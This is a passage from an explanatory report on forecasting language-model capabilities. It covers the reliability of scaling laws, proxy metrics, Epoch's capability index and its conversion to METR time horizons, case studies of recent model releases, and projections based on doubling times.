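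The method leaves out the hardest problems, which limits its use for predicting dangerous capabilities. The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined when a small model never solves a problem. OpenAI therefore restricted the method to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. Many of the abilities that evaluators worry about never appear in small models.

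The average logarithm of the pass rate also differs from an ordinary score. Two problems with pass rates of 1% and 100% have the same average logarithm as two problems at 10% each, although the average pass rate is 50.5% in the first case and 10% in the second. OpenAI thus correctly predicted a particular metric on a selected set of problems, and a single successful prediction can't establish how often the method would succeed.

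David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) reports a broader test. Owen collected scores for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. He fitted sigmoids to the scores of the less capable models and compared the predictions with the scores of the more capable ones. For aggregate scores on two large benchmarks, BIG-Bench and MMLU, the average error was about 6 percentage points when he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in scale, and it grew as he extrapolated further.

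Errors varied much more on individual tasks. Over half the tasks had errors below 10%, but some had far larger ones, especially multiple-choice tasks. A sigmoid fitted only to models scoring near chance also gives little indication of when performance will start to rise. Even an aggregate forecast can be imprecise about the compute needed to reach a given score. Owen estimated by extrapolation that human-level performance on BIG-Bench would take around 6 × 10^25 operations, but that a 90% chance of reaching it would take about eight times as much compute.

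### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Many tasks give no credit for a partly correct answer, so steady improvement on the individual steps looks like a sudden gain in the score. If a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds on about 1% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds on 12%, at 95% on 36%, and at 99% on 82%.

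Multiple-choice scoring causes a different problem. The score depends on whether the correct option gets more probability than every wrong one, but the loss on the correct answer doesn't measure the probabilities of the wrong ones. For example, a larger model might raise the correct option from 10% to 20% and a wrong option from 5% to 25%. Its loss would improve, but it would now choose the wrong option.

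Researchers disagree about how many sudden gains are real. Some think they come from the scoring rule. In the 20-step task, the logarithm of the success rate rises smoothly, so a finer metric would have shown the improvement all along. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite evidence that this explains some cases, and other evidence that certain breakthroughs remain "stubbornly emergent" whatever the metric. The scoring rule may well explain the sudden gains on most tasks, but a forecaster who needs to know whether a model can complete the whole task still has to convert the smooth metric back into a success rate, which rises steeply.

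Scores on some tasks fall as models get larger. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### How often a simple law fits

Lourie, Hu and Cho set out to learn how common these irregularities are. They took the results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks, including tasks outside the 17 used for the average. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as:

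y = a × e^(cx) + b

Here y is the task score and x is the model's loss on a validation text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met that standard. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped in a way that is hard to extrapolate.

Small changes in the setup, such as the choice of validation text, could alter the trend. Researchers need a common validation text to compare models trained on different data. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the validation text came from C4. When the validation text was computer code, the C4 models appeared much better. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, switching from C4 to code reversed which dataset looked better.

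In a comparison of ten tasks used by both Gadre and colleagues and another research team, three followed different trends in the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other, which used more answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

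The BoolQ case suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular with better data, so 39% is not a fixed property of language tasks. The paper limits its conclusion to current practice and notes that better techniques may overcome the difficulty. The share of tasks with accurate forecasts could also be lower than 39%, because the figure counts close fits to existing results, and a curve that fits those well can still mispredict a larger model. To use a scaling law for a task, an evaluator needs evidence from that task in the same setup, preferably from a larger model left out of the fit.

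### Averages, finer metrics and heavy sampling

The 39% result comes from the same experiments as Gadre and colleagues' success. Averaging across tasks accounts for part of the difference. If predictions for 17 tasks each had an independent error of 8 points, the error of their average would be only about 2 points. Task selection also helped, because Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. An average is useful for comparing ways to train a model, but much less useful for predicting one capability, such as hacking.

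Sampling a model many times and using finer metrics can provide information about its ability even when it usually fails. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem on 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and measured the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed. They then fitted the negative logarithm of that chance with the same kind of scaling law used for loss.

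On GSM8K, the constant term in the law disappeared by about 100 attempts. The exponent rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000, so the chance of at least one success improved faster with compute when the model had more attempts. But the extra attempts didn't make forecasts reliable across a larger gap in compute. In a back-test on the largest Pythia model, predictions for 1 or 100 attempts became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about 1/100 of its compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models with at least about 1/30 of its compute.

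At best, predictions for 1 or 100 attempts were off by around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 10%, the prediction would be between about 8% and 13%.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting from the probability that a model assigns to a written reference solution, which can be measured even if the model never succeeds at the task. The coefficients of the law based on this probability stayed stable even when it was fitted only to models with 100,000 times less compute than the target. But its forecasts were only about as accurate as those of the other laws, slightly better for few attempts and slightly worse for many.

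Another option is to fine-tune the small models by training them further on examples of the task. This can bring out an ability that untuned models show only at a larger scale. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* with chess models of up to a billion parameters. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining (the initial training on a large body of data) scored higher after fine-tuning on puzzles. Small models can therefore reveal useful differences once they do the task well enough for their ability to be measured.

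### The cost of poorly tuned small models

A small model can also be a poor guide to a larger one because its developers trained it badly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on one with 268 million. They varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 combinations they saw no law, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. The law was clear but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate only with 256.

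Small models need this effort because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An evaluator who tries the same few settings at every size will therefore tend to underestimate the smallest models most. The fitted curve will fall too steeply and overestimate the target model, just as testing an older model poorly exaggerates a trend over time.

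One refinement, gradually lowering the learning rate during training, cut the squared error on the test model by 98%. This may help explain why OpenAI reported successful predictions using 1,000 times less compute, while Schaeffer and colleagues needed models within a factor of 100. OpenAI trained its small models with the same methods as GPT-4, whereas the Pythia data included many checkpoints saved before training finished.

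Even with good tuning, Lourie and colleagues found that their scaling laws held up over only about one order of magnitude. When they fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs and extrapolated further, the curves diverged, mainly because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely.

In the invented example, the law L = 1.50 + 1.2 × C^(−0.078) has an irreducible loss 0.2 lower than the original law's. It still matches the losses of all four small models to within 0.01, so we can't tell from those losses which law is right. For the target, it predicts a loss about 0.013 lower and a score of 68% instead of 63%. At a thousand times the compute of model D, the gap in loss would be about three times as large.

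### Better predictors than ordinary loss

Ordinary loss weights every token equally, although some tokens matter much more to a task than others. It also predicts task performance poorly when the training data change. *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compares two series of models trained on different mixtures of the same sources. With equal compute, they scored differently on tests such as HellaSwag. The paper then gives each token in 550 validation examples its own weight, learned from the losses and scores of existing models. The weighted loss predicted scores on six benchmarks with mean squared errors of around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

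Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, changed the validation text instead. They used a language model to extract the concepts behind 16 benchmarks, then had a model rewrite related passages from a large web collection as new questions, analyses and solutions. This text is deliberately "out of distribution", meaning that it differs from the training data. When they switched a model's training data partway through training, the relation between loss on ordinary validation text and benchmark scores jumped, but the relation between loss on the new text and scores stayed almost continuous.

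The curves had an average squared error of 0.00151, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4 points. This measures how closely the curves fit models whose scores were already known, so it is weaker evidence of predictive accuracy than an equally small error on an unseen larger model would be.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) directly tests forecasts based on proxy metrics, which are statistics of how a model processes an expert's written solution. The researchers feed the solution to the model and, at each token, record figures such as whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices. They average these figures, often giving more weight to rare tokens or to points where the model is uncertain. Because the model doesn't have to produce an answer, the metrics can show progress even in a model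 that always fails.

They tested the method on the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, which has many public intermediate checkpoints. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted scores at 1.4 million steps, which took about 18 times as much compute. The table gives errors in percentage points for four of the ten benchmarks and for the average of all ten.

| Benchmark | Proxy metric | Ordinary loss | Compute |
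|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy metric halved the average error, but it was the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks, and a simpler method was much better on ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. A close fit to the early checkpoints also didn't guarantee an accurate prediction: all three curves fit them closely on HellaSwag, but two missed the final score by about 10 points.

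These results come from one model's training run, and Patel and colleagues leave open whether the same curves hold across model sizes. The forecast covered multiple-choice benchmarks, not hard reasoning problems or the long agent tasks used to measure time horizons.

Proxy metrics seem to work better when the evaluator only needs a ranking. Patel and colleagues used tiny models to judge which of 25 training datasets would produce the best billion-parameter model. With proxy metrics, they ordered more than 85% of the dataset pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's training compute. Scoring the small models on the benchmarks took roughly 10,000 times more compute to reach the same accuracy. A correct ranking helps a developer choose training data, but it doesn't predict the resulting model's score.

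### Post-training and reasoning

The laws so far describe pretraining, but developers then post-train the model with methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training mattered less to forecasts of exam scores in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Since then, reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to checkable problems has become a central way to improve reasoning, so two models with the same pretraining loss can end up with different abilities.

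Shen and colleagues studied the connection in chess, where they could control both stages and check every move. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the results followed this law:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

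L is the pretraining loss, C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f(L) gives the score a model would reach with C_ref. The slope g, which depends on the number of parameters N and the number of pretraining tokens T, is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in C_RL.

Among models given the same amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss still predicted the final score very well. The rank correlation had a magnitude between 0.93 and 0.99, and was strongest with the most reinforcement learning. But models with more pretraining data also gained more from each additional unit of reinforcement learning. An evaluator who measures the gain on a lightly trained small model and adds it to the target's predicted score will therefore probably underestimate the target. The formula also works only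 before scores start to level off, and evaluators can't tell from short runs at what score that will happen.

A smaller check in mathematics showed the same pattern across 14 checkpoints of a billion-parameter language model. That is encouraging, but both experiments were far below the scale of a leading model and used only one type of reward.

Post-training can also improve one measure of success without improving another. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning steadily raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt, but for the larger models it barely changed, and occasionally lowered, the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. On hard puzzles, it brought out some correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones. A law fitted to single-attempt results will therefore mispredict success when the model is allowed many attempts.

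A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can use more compute on a problem without further training, so its score no longer depends on training compute alone. The token budget can change the result considerably, as it did in AISI's tests of agents. A scaling law for such models therefore needs a stated token budget, and the reference models need to have been run with the same one.

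The benefit of reasoning can depend on model size. Shen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on only the answers to chess puzzles with models fine-tuned on reasoning followed by answers. At larger scales, the models trained with reasoning were more likely to find a solution within 16 attempts, especially on harder puzzles, while the gain from training on answers alone shrank. If that holds beyond chess, an evaluator who measures the benefit of reasoning on small models will underestimate what it adds to a large one.

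## Predicting one test result from scores on other tests

Fitting a scaling law requires a series of smaller models, which usually only the developer has. An outsider is more likely to have the target model's published scores on a few benchmarks. These are often available on the day of release, weeks before METR can finish its own runs. The outsider can combine the scores into a single capability index, then use reference models to learn how the index relates to the missing result.

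### Putting models on one scale

The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time horizon. C_m is the capability of model m, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b on the same scale, so a model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point, and it is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer to each other in difficulty.

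Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

An ARC-AGI score measures capability more precisely than a WeirdML score, but only for models in a narrow range around 145.

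Two models can be compared even if they share no tests, as long as other models connect them. In this invented example, every test has a slope of 0.1 and Model P is fixed at 130:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 73% | 27% | not run |
| Model Q | not run | 73% | 27% |
| Model R | not run | not run | 50% |

With that slope, a model that scores 73% on a test is 10 points above the test's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is 10 points below. P's scores therefore place Test 1 at 120 and Test 2 at 140. Q is 10 points above Test 2, at 150, which places Test 3 at 160. R scores 50% on Test 3, so it is also at 160, 30 points above P.

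An error anywhere in the chain affects everything after it. Suppose Q's developer had tuned Q for Test 2, raising its score there to 82%. Q would move up to 155 and Test 3 to 165. R would also gain 5 points without being retested.

The real data have many such chains, and the fit finds the values that best match all of them. Ho and colleagues' original version used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale is arbitrary, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

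Scores near 0% or 100% give little information about capability, so Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Most models still score near the bottom of the scale on new benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result. The fit will then overestimate the capability of the first model to do well on one, until other models' scores correct the difficulty estimate.

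### From the index to a time horizon

The calibration step takes reference models that have both an index value and a measured time horizon h, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

ln h = a + bC

The forecaster then puts the target model's C into the fitted line. Ho and colleagues fitted this line on a random sample of about 60% of the models with METR horizons and checked it on the rest. They got h = e^(3.69C − 4.58), where h is in minutes and C is on the paper's original scale, on which one unit is a very large step. On the held-out models, the line accounted for 85% of the variation in the log horizon (R² = 0.85).

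GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 on that scale, for which the line gives 181 minutes. METR's figure at the time was 137 minutes, so the prediction was about a third too high. METR later enlarged its task suite and revised the figure to 214 minutes, which made the same prediction 15% too low. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the line gives 37 minutes, but the measured figure was 59. A fit with an R² of 0.85 can still produce errors of this size.

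Uncertainty in the ECI adds uncertainty to any time horizon predicted from it. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3. At 5 points per doubling, the top of that interval implies a horizon 1.9 times as long as the bottom, even if the conversion from ECI to horizon is exact.

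### Two models released on the same day

Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. An independent forecaster estimated their time horizons from their benchmark scores before METR published its own figures. He added four newer benchmarks to Epoch's data, because some recent models had few other scores, and refitted the index on ten difficult or agentic tests. He then fitted the line to eight reference models from 2025, giving more weight to the more capable ones.

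The two models had only one test in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. Otherwise the Codex estimate depended on SWE-Bench Pro and Cybench, while the Opus estimate depended on ARC-AGI-2, GDPval-AA and a version of SWE-bench Verified. Opus did extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, the test with the highest difficulty in the fit, and its predicted horizon was far above what the forecaster's Twitter followers expected.

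He didn't trust this result because he suspected that both companies had published the scores that made their models look good. He had also noticed that Anthropic's earlier models scored slightly below the line, while several of OpenAI's scored above it. He therefore lowered his guess for Opus until his guesses for the two models were nearly equal.

METR published its measurements on 20 February. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) records them as 870 minutes for Opus and 390 for Codex. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered both figures.

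| 50% time horizon | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus relative to Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter followers' average | 7.9 h | 8.7 h | 0.9 times |
| Forecaster's own guess | 8.7 h | 8.25 h | 1.1 times |
| METR, as first published | 14.5 h | 6.5 h | 2.2 times |
| METR, after the March correction | 12.0 h | about 5.8 h | 2.1 times |

The forecaster's guesses differed from the corrected figures by a factor of about 1.4 for each model, and his followers' guesses differed by about 1.5. That is reasonably accurate for guesses made within days of release. But METR found that Opus's horizon was about twice as long as the other model's, while the forecaster's guesses implied almost no difference and his followers ranked the two models in the wrong order.

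The fitted order also changed when new data came in. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, and the forecaster refitted the index to include them. Gemini's high score on ARC-AGI-2 made that test look easier than before, while SWE-Bench Pro now looked harder. Opus lost credit for its best result and Codex gained some, so the refit put Codex slightly ahead, even though neither model had any new scores. As in the example with Models P, Q and R, a change in one model's results changed the estimates for others through the tests they shared.

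The first fit put Opus well ahead, as METR later did, but this is little evidence that the fit was sound, because the result depended on a difficulty estimate that did not hold up when one more model was added. The forecaster's correction for each developer's past record was also in the wrong direction, as Opus scored above his guess and Codex scored below it. With eight reference models split among several companies, an apparent pattern in developers' records can easily arise by chance.

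METR's measurement of Opus was very uncertain. Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* gives METR's original 95% interval as 6 to 98 hours, which contains both guesses. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the method's stability than about its accuracy.

### Mythos Preview and its two checkpoints

In spring 2026, Anthropic began publishing an internal version of the ECI in its system cards, the technical documents it releases with new models. The internal version uses Epoch's method but adds Anthropic's own benchmarks. A third-party summary headed *Epoch AI* describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal data to the public data, so the two indices are not directly comparable. A forecaster has to fit a new line to Anthropic's numbers instead of using one fitted to Epoch's.

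Alexander Barry, a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch, did this in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. Anthropic had published only a plot, so he read the values off it. He then fitted separate lines for the 50% and 80% horizons, with an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon. From these lines, he predicted horizons of 40.3 hours at 50% and 5.5 hours at 80% for Claude Mythos Preview, and 18.8 hours and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.7.

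The scale in Anthropic's first plot was wrong because the value of 130 was assigned to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This doesn't affect the predictions, because stretching or shifting the whole scale only changes a and b in the fitted line. But it would mislead anyone who read the index values as if they were on Epoch's scale.

Changing the benchmarks did affect the predictions. For the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic calculated the new model's index from 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. Barry assumed this applied to every value on the new plot, since they had all moved slightly. When he refitted the lines in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the predicted time horizon for Mythos Preview fell by about 16%, to 33.8 hours at 50% and 4.6 hours at 80%, although the model had not changed.

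Barry had pointed out in advance that METR's suite could not measure a 50% horizon of 40 hours, so the 80% horizon was the one to check. METR's result was 3 hours 6 minutes. Barry's original prediction was 1.8 times as long, and his revised prediction was 1.5 times as long.

However, METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview from February or March, while Anthropic's index described the version launched on 7 April. The measured horizon could be shorter because the early version was less capable, because the line overpredicts, or both. On Epoch's public scale, factors of 1.5 to 1.8 correspond to about 3 or 4 points, or roughly three months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. That would be a large gain between versions perhaps a month or two apart. But Barry notes that AISI found a substantial gap between the same two versions on some of its hacking tests, so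 a large gain in software work is also plausible.

The result at 50% doesn't help test Barry's method, because METR could only place the early version's horizon above 16 hours. That fits a prediction of 40 hours, but it would fit one of 17 hours equally well. A real test would need an 80% horizon for the launch version, Anthropic's index for the early version, or an 80% horizon for Opus 4.7, which METR's public list lacked.

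### Why a high R² is weak evidence here

R² depends on how widely the reference models are spread as well as on how closely they follow the line, so even a value above 0.99 does not make a prediction nearly certain. Suppose the line typically misses by 0.2 doublings, or about 15%. If the reference models' horizons have a standard deviation of 2 doublings, R² is 1 − 0.2²/2², or 0.99. If the standard deviation is only 0.4 doublings, the same typical error gives an R² of 1 − 0.2²/0.4², or 0.75. Including older and much weaker models therefore raises R² without improving the prediction for a new model.

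A high R² is easier to get by chance when there are few models. Ho and colleagues also tried to predict time horizons from individual benchmarks. FrontierMath gave an R² of 0.97, higher than the full index did, but it shared only about ten models with METR's data, and they did not conclude that it was the better predictor. The median R² across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, had a negative R² on the held-out models, meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average.

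Newer models tend to have both a higher index and a longer horizon, so the two would rise together even if the index contained no information beyond a model's approximate age. Log horizon plotted against release date is also close to a straight line, so an index is useful only if it predicts which models will be above or below that trend.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex are a useful test because they came out on the same day. Release date therefore predicts the same horizon for both, and any predicted difference has to come from the benchmarks. The order predicted from the benchmarks reversed after Gemini's scores arrived. This is only one pair of models, but it bears directly on what the index adds beyond release date, which a high R² across several years of progress does not.

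*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the ECI and time-horizon graphs are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis, and that neither really measures AI capability. On this view, a close fit between them shows that a formula can convert one scale into the other, but doesn't independently confirm either. That seems right about the overall trend, though a reliable conversion may be enough for a forecaster who only wants to know what METR will report.

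### Scores that developers choose to publish

On the day of release, most of a model's scores come from its developer, who decides which ones to publish. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks, each of which measures capability with a random error of 5 ECI points, and publishes the best four. The four highest of ten random errors average about 0.9 standard deviations above zero, so the model's index comes out about 4.5 points too high. If the predicted horizon doubles with every 5 points, it will be almost 1.9 times as long as it should be. The four published scores will also tend to agree more closely than all ten, which makes the index look more precise than it is.

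Selective reporting of scores tends to make the estimate too high because it biases the target model's scores more than the reference models'. Independent evaluators have usually had time to test older models, while a new model has few scores beyond those its developer chose to report. If every developer selected scores in the same way for every model, the bias would largely cancel, because the reference models' indices would also be too high and the fitted line would already allow for it.

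Epoch acknowledges the problem and tries to reduce it by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report a model's score whether or not it is flattering. These results take time, so an index calculated a month after release should be more trustworthy than one from the first day. Anyone who has to make a forecast sooner can at least check for missing scores. The forecaster was suspicious partly because Opus 4.6 had no SWE-Bench Pro score, although METR's result suggests that he lowered his estimate too far.

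Developers can also train a model to do well on particular benchmarks. In that case, even a complete list of scores would overstate the model's capability.

### One number for many abilities

Two models with the same index can have quite different strengths. Ho and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing each model's actual score on a benchmark with the score predicted from its capability. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They also cite a separate analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension that its author called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

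METR's tasks are mostly software work, so the errors from a single index are partly predictable. If a coding specialist's published scores are mainly in mathematics and vision, its index will understate its ability on METR's tasks, and the forecast will be too low. Epoch similarly notes that specialised models can receive a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with four abilities per model. It also includes human test-takers, because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, and no single scale of difficulty can represent that. More dimensions can describe a model's strengths better, but estimating them requires more data. If a new model has only four or five published scores, the estimates of its four abilities will be poor.

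A more basic worry is that the index may mostly reflect a model's size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models and found that the main factor standard methods extracted from the scores was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Modelling size separately from ability produced estimates that predicted scores on held-out tests more accurately. A size-driven index can still predict well while bigger models are better at everything, but it will fail when a developer improves one ability without making the model bigger, for example through further training on software tasks.

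The choice of benchmarks also affects the ECI. The index uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

### Inferring human times from model results

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) applies item response theory to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It records whether a model succeeded in at least half of its attempts at each task, then fits the same kind of formula as the ECI, but with a separate difficulty and slope for each task. On METR's 170 tasks, which have human completion times, a task's difficulty for models rose linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person (R² = 0.81). Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

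This relation lets an evaluator estimate how long new tasks would take a person without timing anyone. The evaluator can run a range of models on the tasks, fit their difficulties, and convert those into minutes. The relation also directly gives a model's 50% horizon, which is the human time that corresponds to a difficulty equal to the model's ability.

The R² of 0.81 here is in some ways stronger evidence than Barry's 0.99, because it comes from 170 tasks instead of a short series of models that improve with time. It is still raised by the wide range of task lengths, which run from seconds to many hours for people. A more demanding check used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges with recorded human solving times that was not used in the calibration. R² fell to 0.45, but 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of 2 of the recorded time. Language models that estimated the times from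 task descriptions ranked the challenges sensibly but consistently overestimated the times.

The Cybench check left out every challenge that no model had solved, because the method can't estimate their difficulty reliably. An evaluator estimating a frontier model's limits would most want to include those challenges. The straight line is also only an approximation. In Fithian's more flexible fit to METR's data, difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so predicted times in that range are likely to be inaccurate.

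Liu and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every six months, which is similar to METR's trend, without using human times for most of their tasks. Their estimates of the horizon lengths themselves agree less well with METR's. They put the best model's 50% horizon at roughly two hours, while METR had measured about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which is in both datasets. They also rank Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, whereas Epoch ranked Gemini first, and they suspect that the different mix of benchmarks explains the change in order.

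### When only an overall score is available

Many benchmarks publish a single percentage per model, with no results for individual tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes a way to get a time horizon from that percentage and a list of estimated task lengths. It uses the logistic curve from the original horizon, with an adjustment for guessing:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) × σ(β(log h − log t))

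Here c is the chance of guessing the right answer and t is the length of the task. One overall score can't determine both h and β, so METR sets β to 0.6, roughly the average β on METR's own tasks. It then searches for the h at which the average predicted success equals the model's score.

The assumed slope has little effect on the estimated horizon when a model scores near 50%, but a large effect when it scores much higher or lower. For example, on a hypothetical benchmark with equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks and no chance of guessing correctly, a model that scores 50% has a one-hour horizon whatever the slope. For a model that scores 80%, a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of about 12.6 hours and a slope of 1.2 gives 4.9 hours, both longer than any task in the benchmark.

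METR found the same error in real data. LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, has a slope much higher than 0.6. When METR used only the overall scores, the high score of OpenAI's o4-mini led to a far longer horizon estimate than the task-level data supported. On METR's own suite, where 0.6 is about right, the shortcut came within a factor of 2 of the full method and usually within 25%. METR therefore recommends the shortcut only when results for tasks or groups of tasks are unavailable.

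The method also fails if longer tasks aren't harder for models. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis when more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25, because success then depends too little on task length for a time horizon to be meaningful. On questions about videos, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly when the video was under two minutes long and 67.4% when it was 30 to 60 minutes long. Extending that gradual decline to 50% would give the model a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR suggests that the percentage of correct answers is more informative in such cases.

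## Projecting a trend over time

To predict what the best models will be able to do in six months, a forecaster usually has to rely on how capable past models were and when they came out. The future models have no benchmark scores to convert because they don't exist yet, and small models trained in the same way are rarely available. Projecting from past models assumes that progress will continue at the same rate and in the same form.

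### Doubling times

If time horizons grow exponentially, the horizon at date t is:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

Here h₀ is the horizon at a starting date t₀, and d is the doubling time. Forecasters estimate d by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. If log₂ h rises by 3 a year, the horizon doubles three times a year and d is four months.

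The result depends on which models are used to fit the trend line. With its January 2026 suite, METR gets a doubling time of 196 days from leading models since 2019, 131 days from those since 2023, and 89 days from those since 2024. People usually round the long-run figure to 7 months and often give the recent rate as 4 months. The table applies three of these rates to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR measured at 162 minutes in November 2025.

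| Doubling time | Horizon after six months | Horizon after one year | Horizon reaches 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4.9 h | 8.9 h | July 2027 |
| 4 months | 7.6 h | 21.6 h | November 2026 |
| 89 days | 11.2 h | 46 h | August 2026 |

The fastest growth rate gives a horizon 2.3 times as long as the slowest after six months, and 5.2 times as long after a year. An error in h₀ changes every projection by the same factor. If the model's true horizon was twice the measured one, every projected horizon in the table doubles and the 20-hour date comes one doubling time sooner. Error in the current measurement therefore usually matters more in a three-month forecast, but by two years the growth rate is usually the larger source of error.

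A short window gives a more relevant rate if progress sped up in 2024, but it contains few models. Only 11 models in the January data were state of the art at release, and only some of those came out in 2024 or later. METR published a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the rate since 2023, but none for the rate since 2024.

*METR Time Horizons* estimates current growth at about 10 times a year (a doubling time of 110 days), up from about 3 times a year before 2024. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending, because a developer can increase that spending much faster than its total budget only while the share is small. The argument is plausible, but there was no clear slowdown by November 2026, when METR's updated measurements still showed exponential growth on tasks with automatically checkable answers, according to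 Newsroom America.

### METR's six-month upper bound

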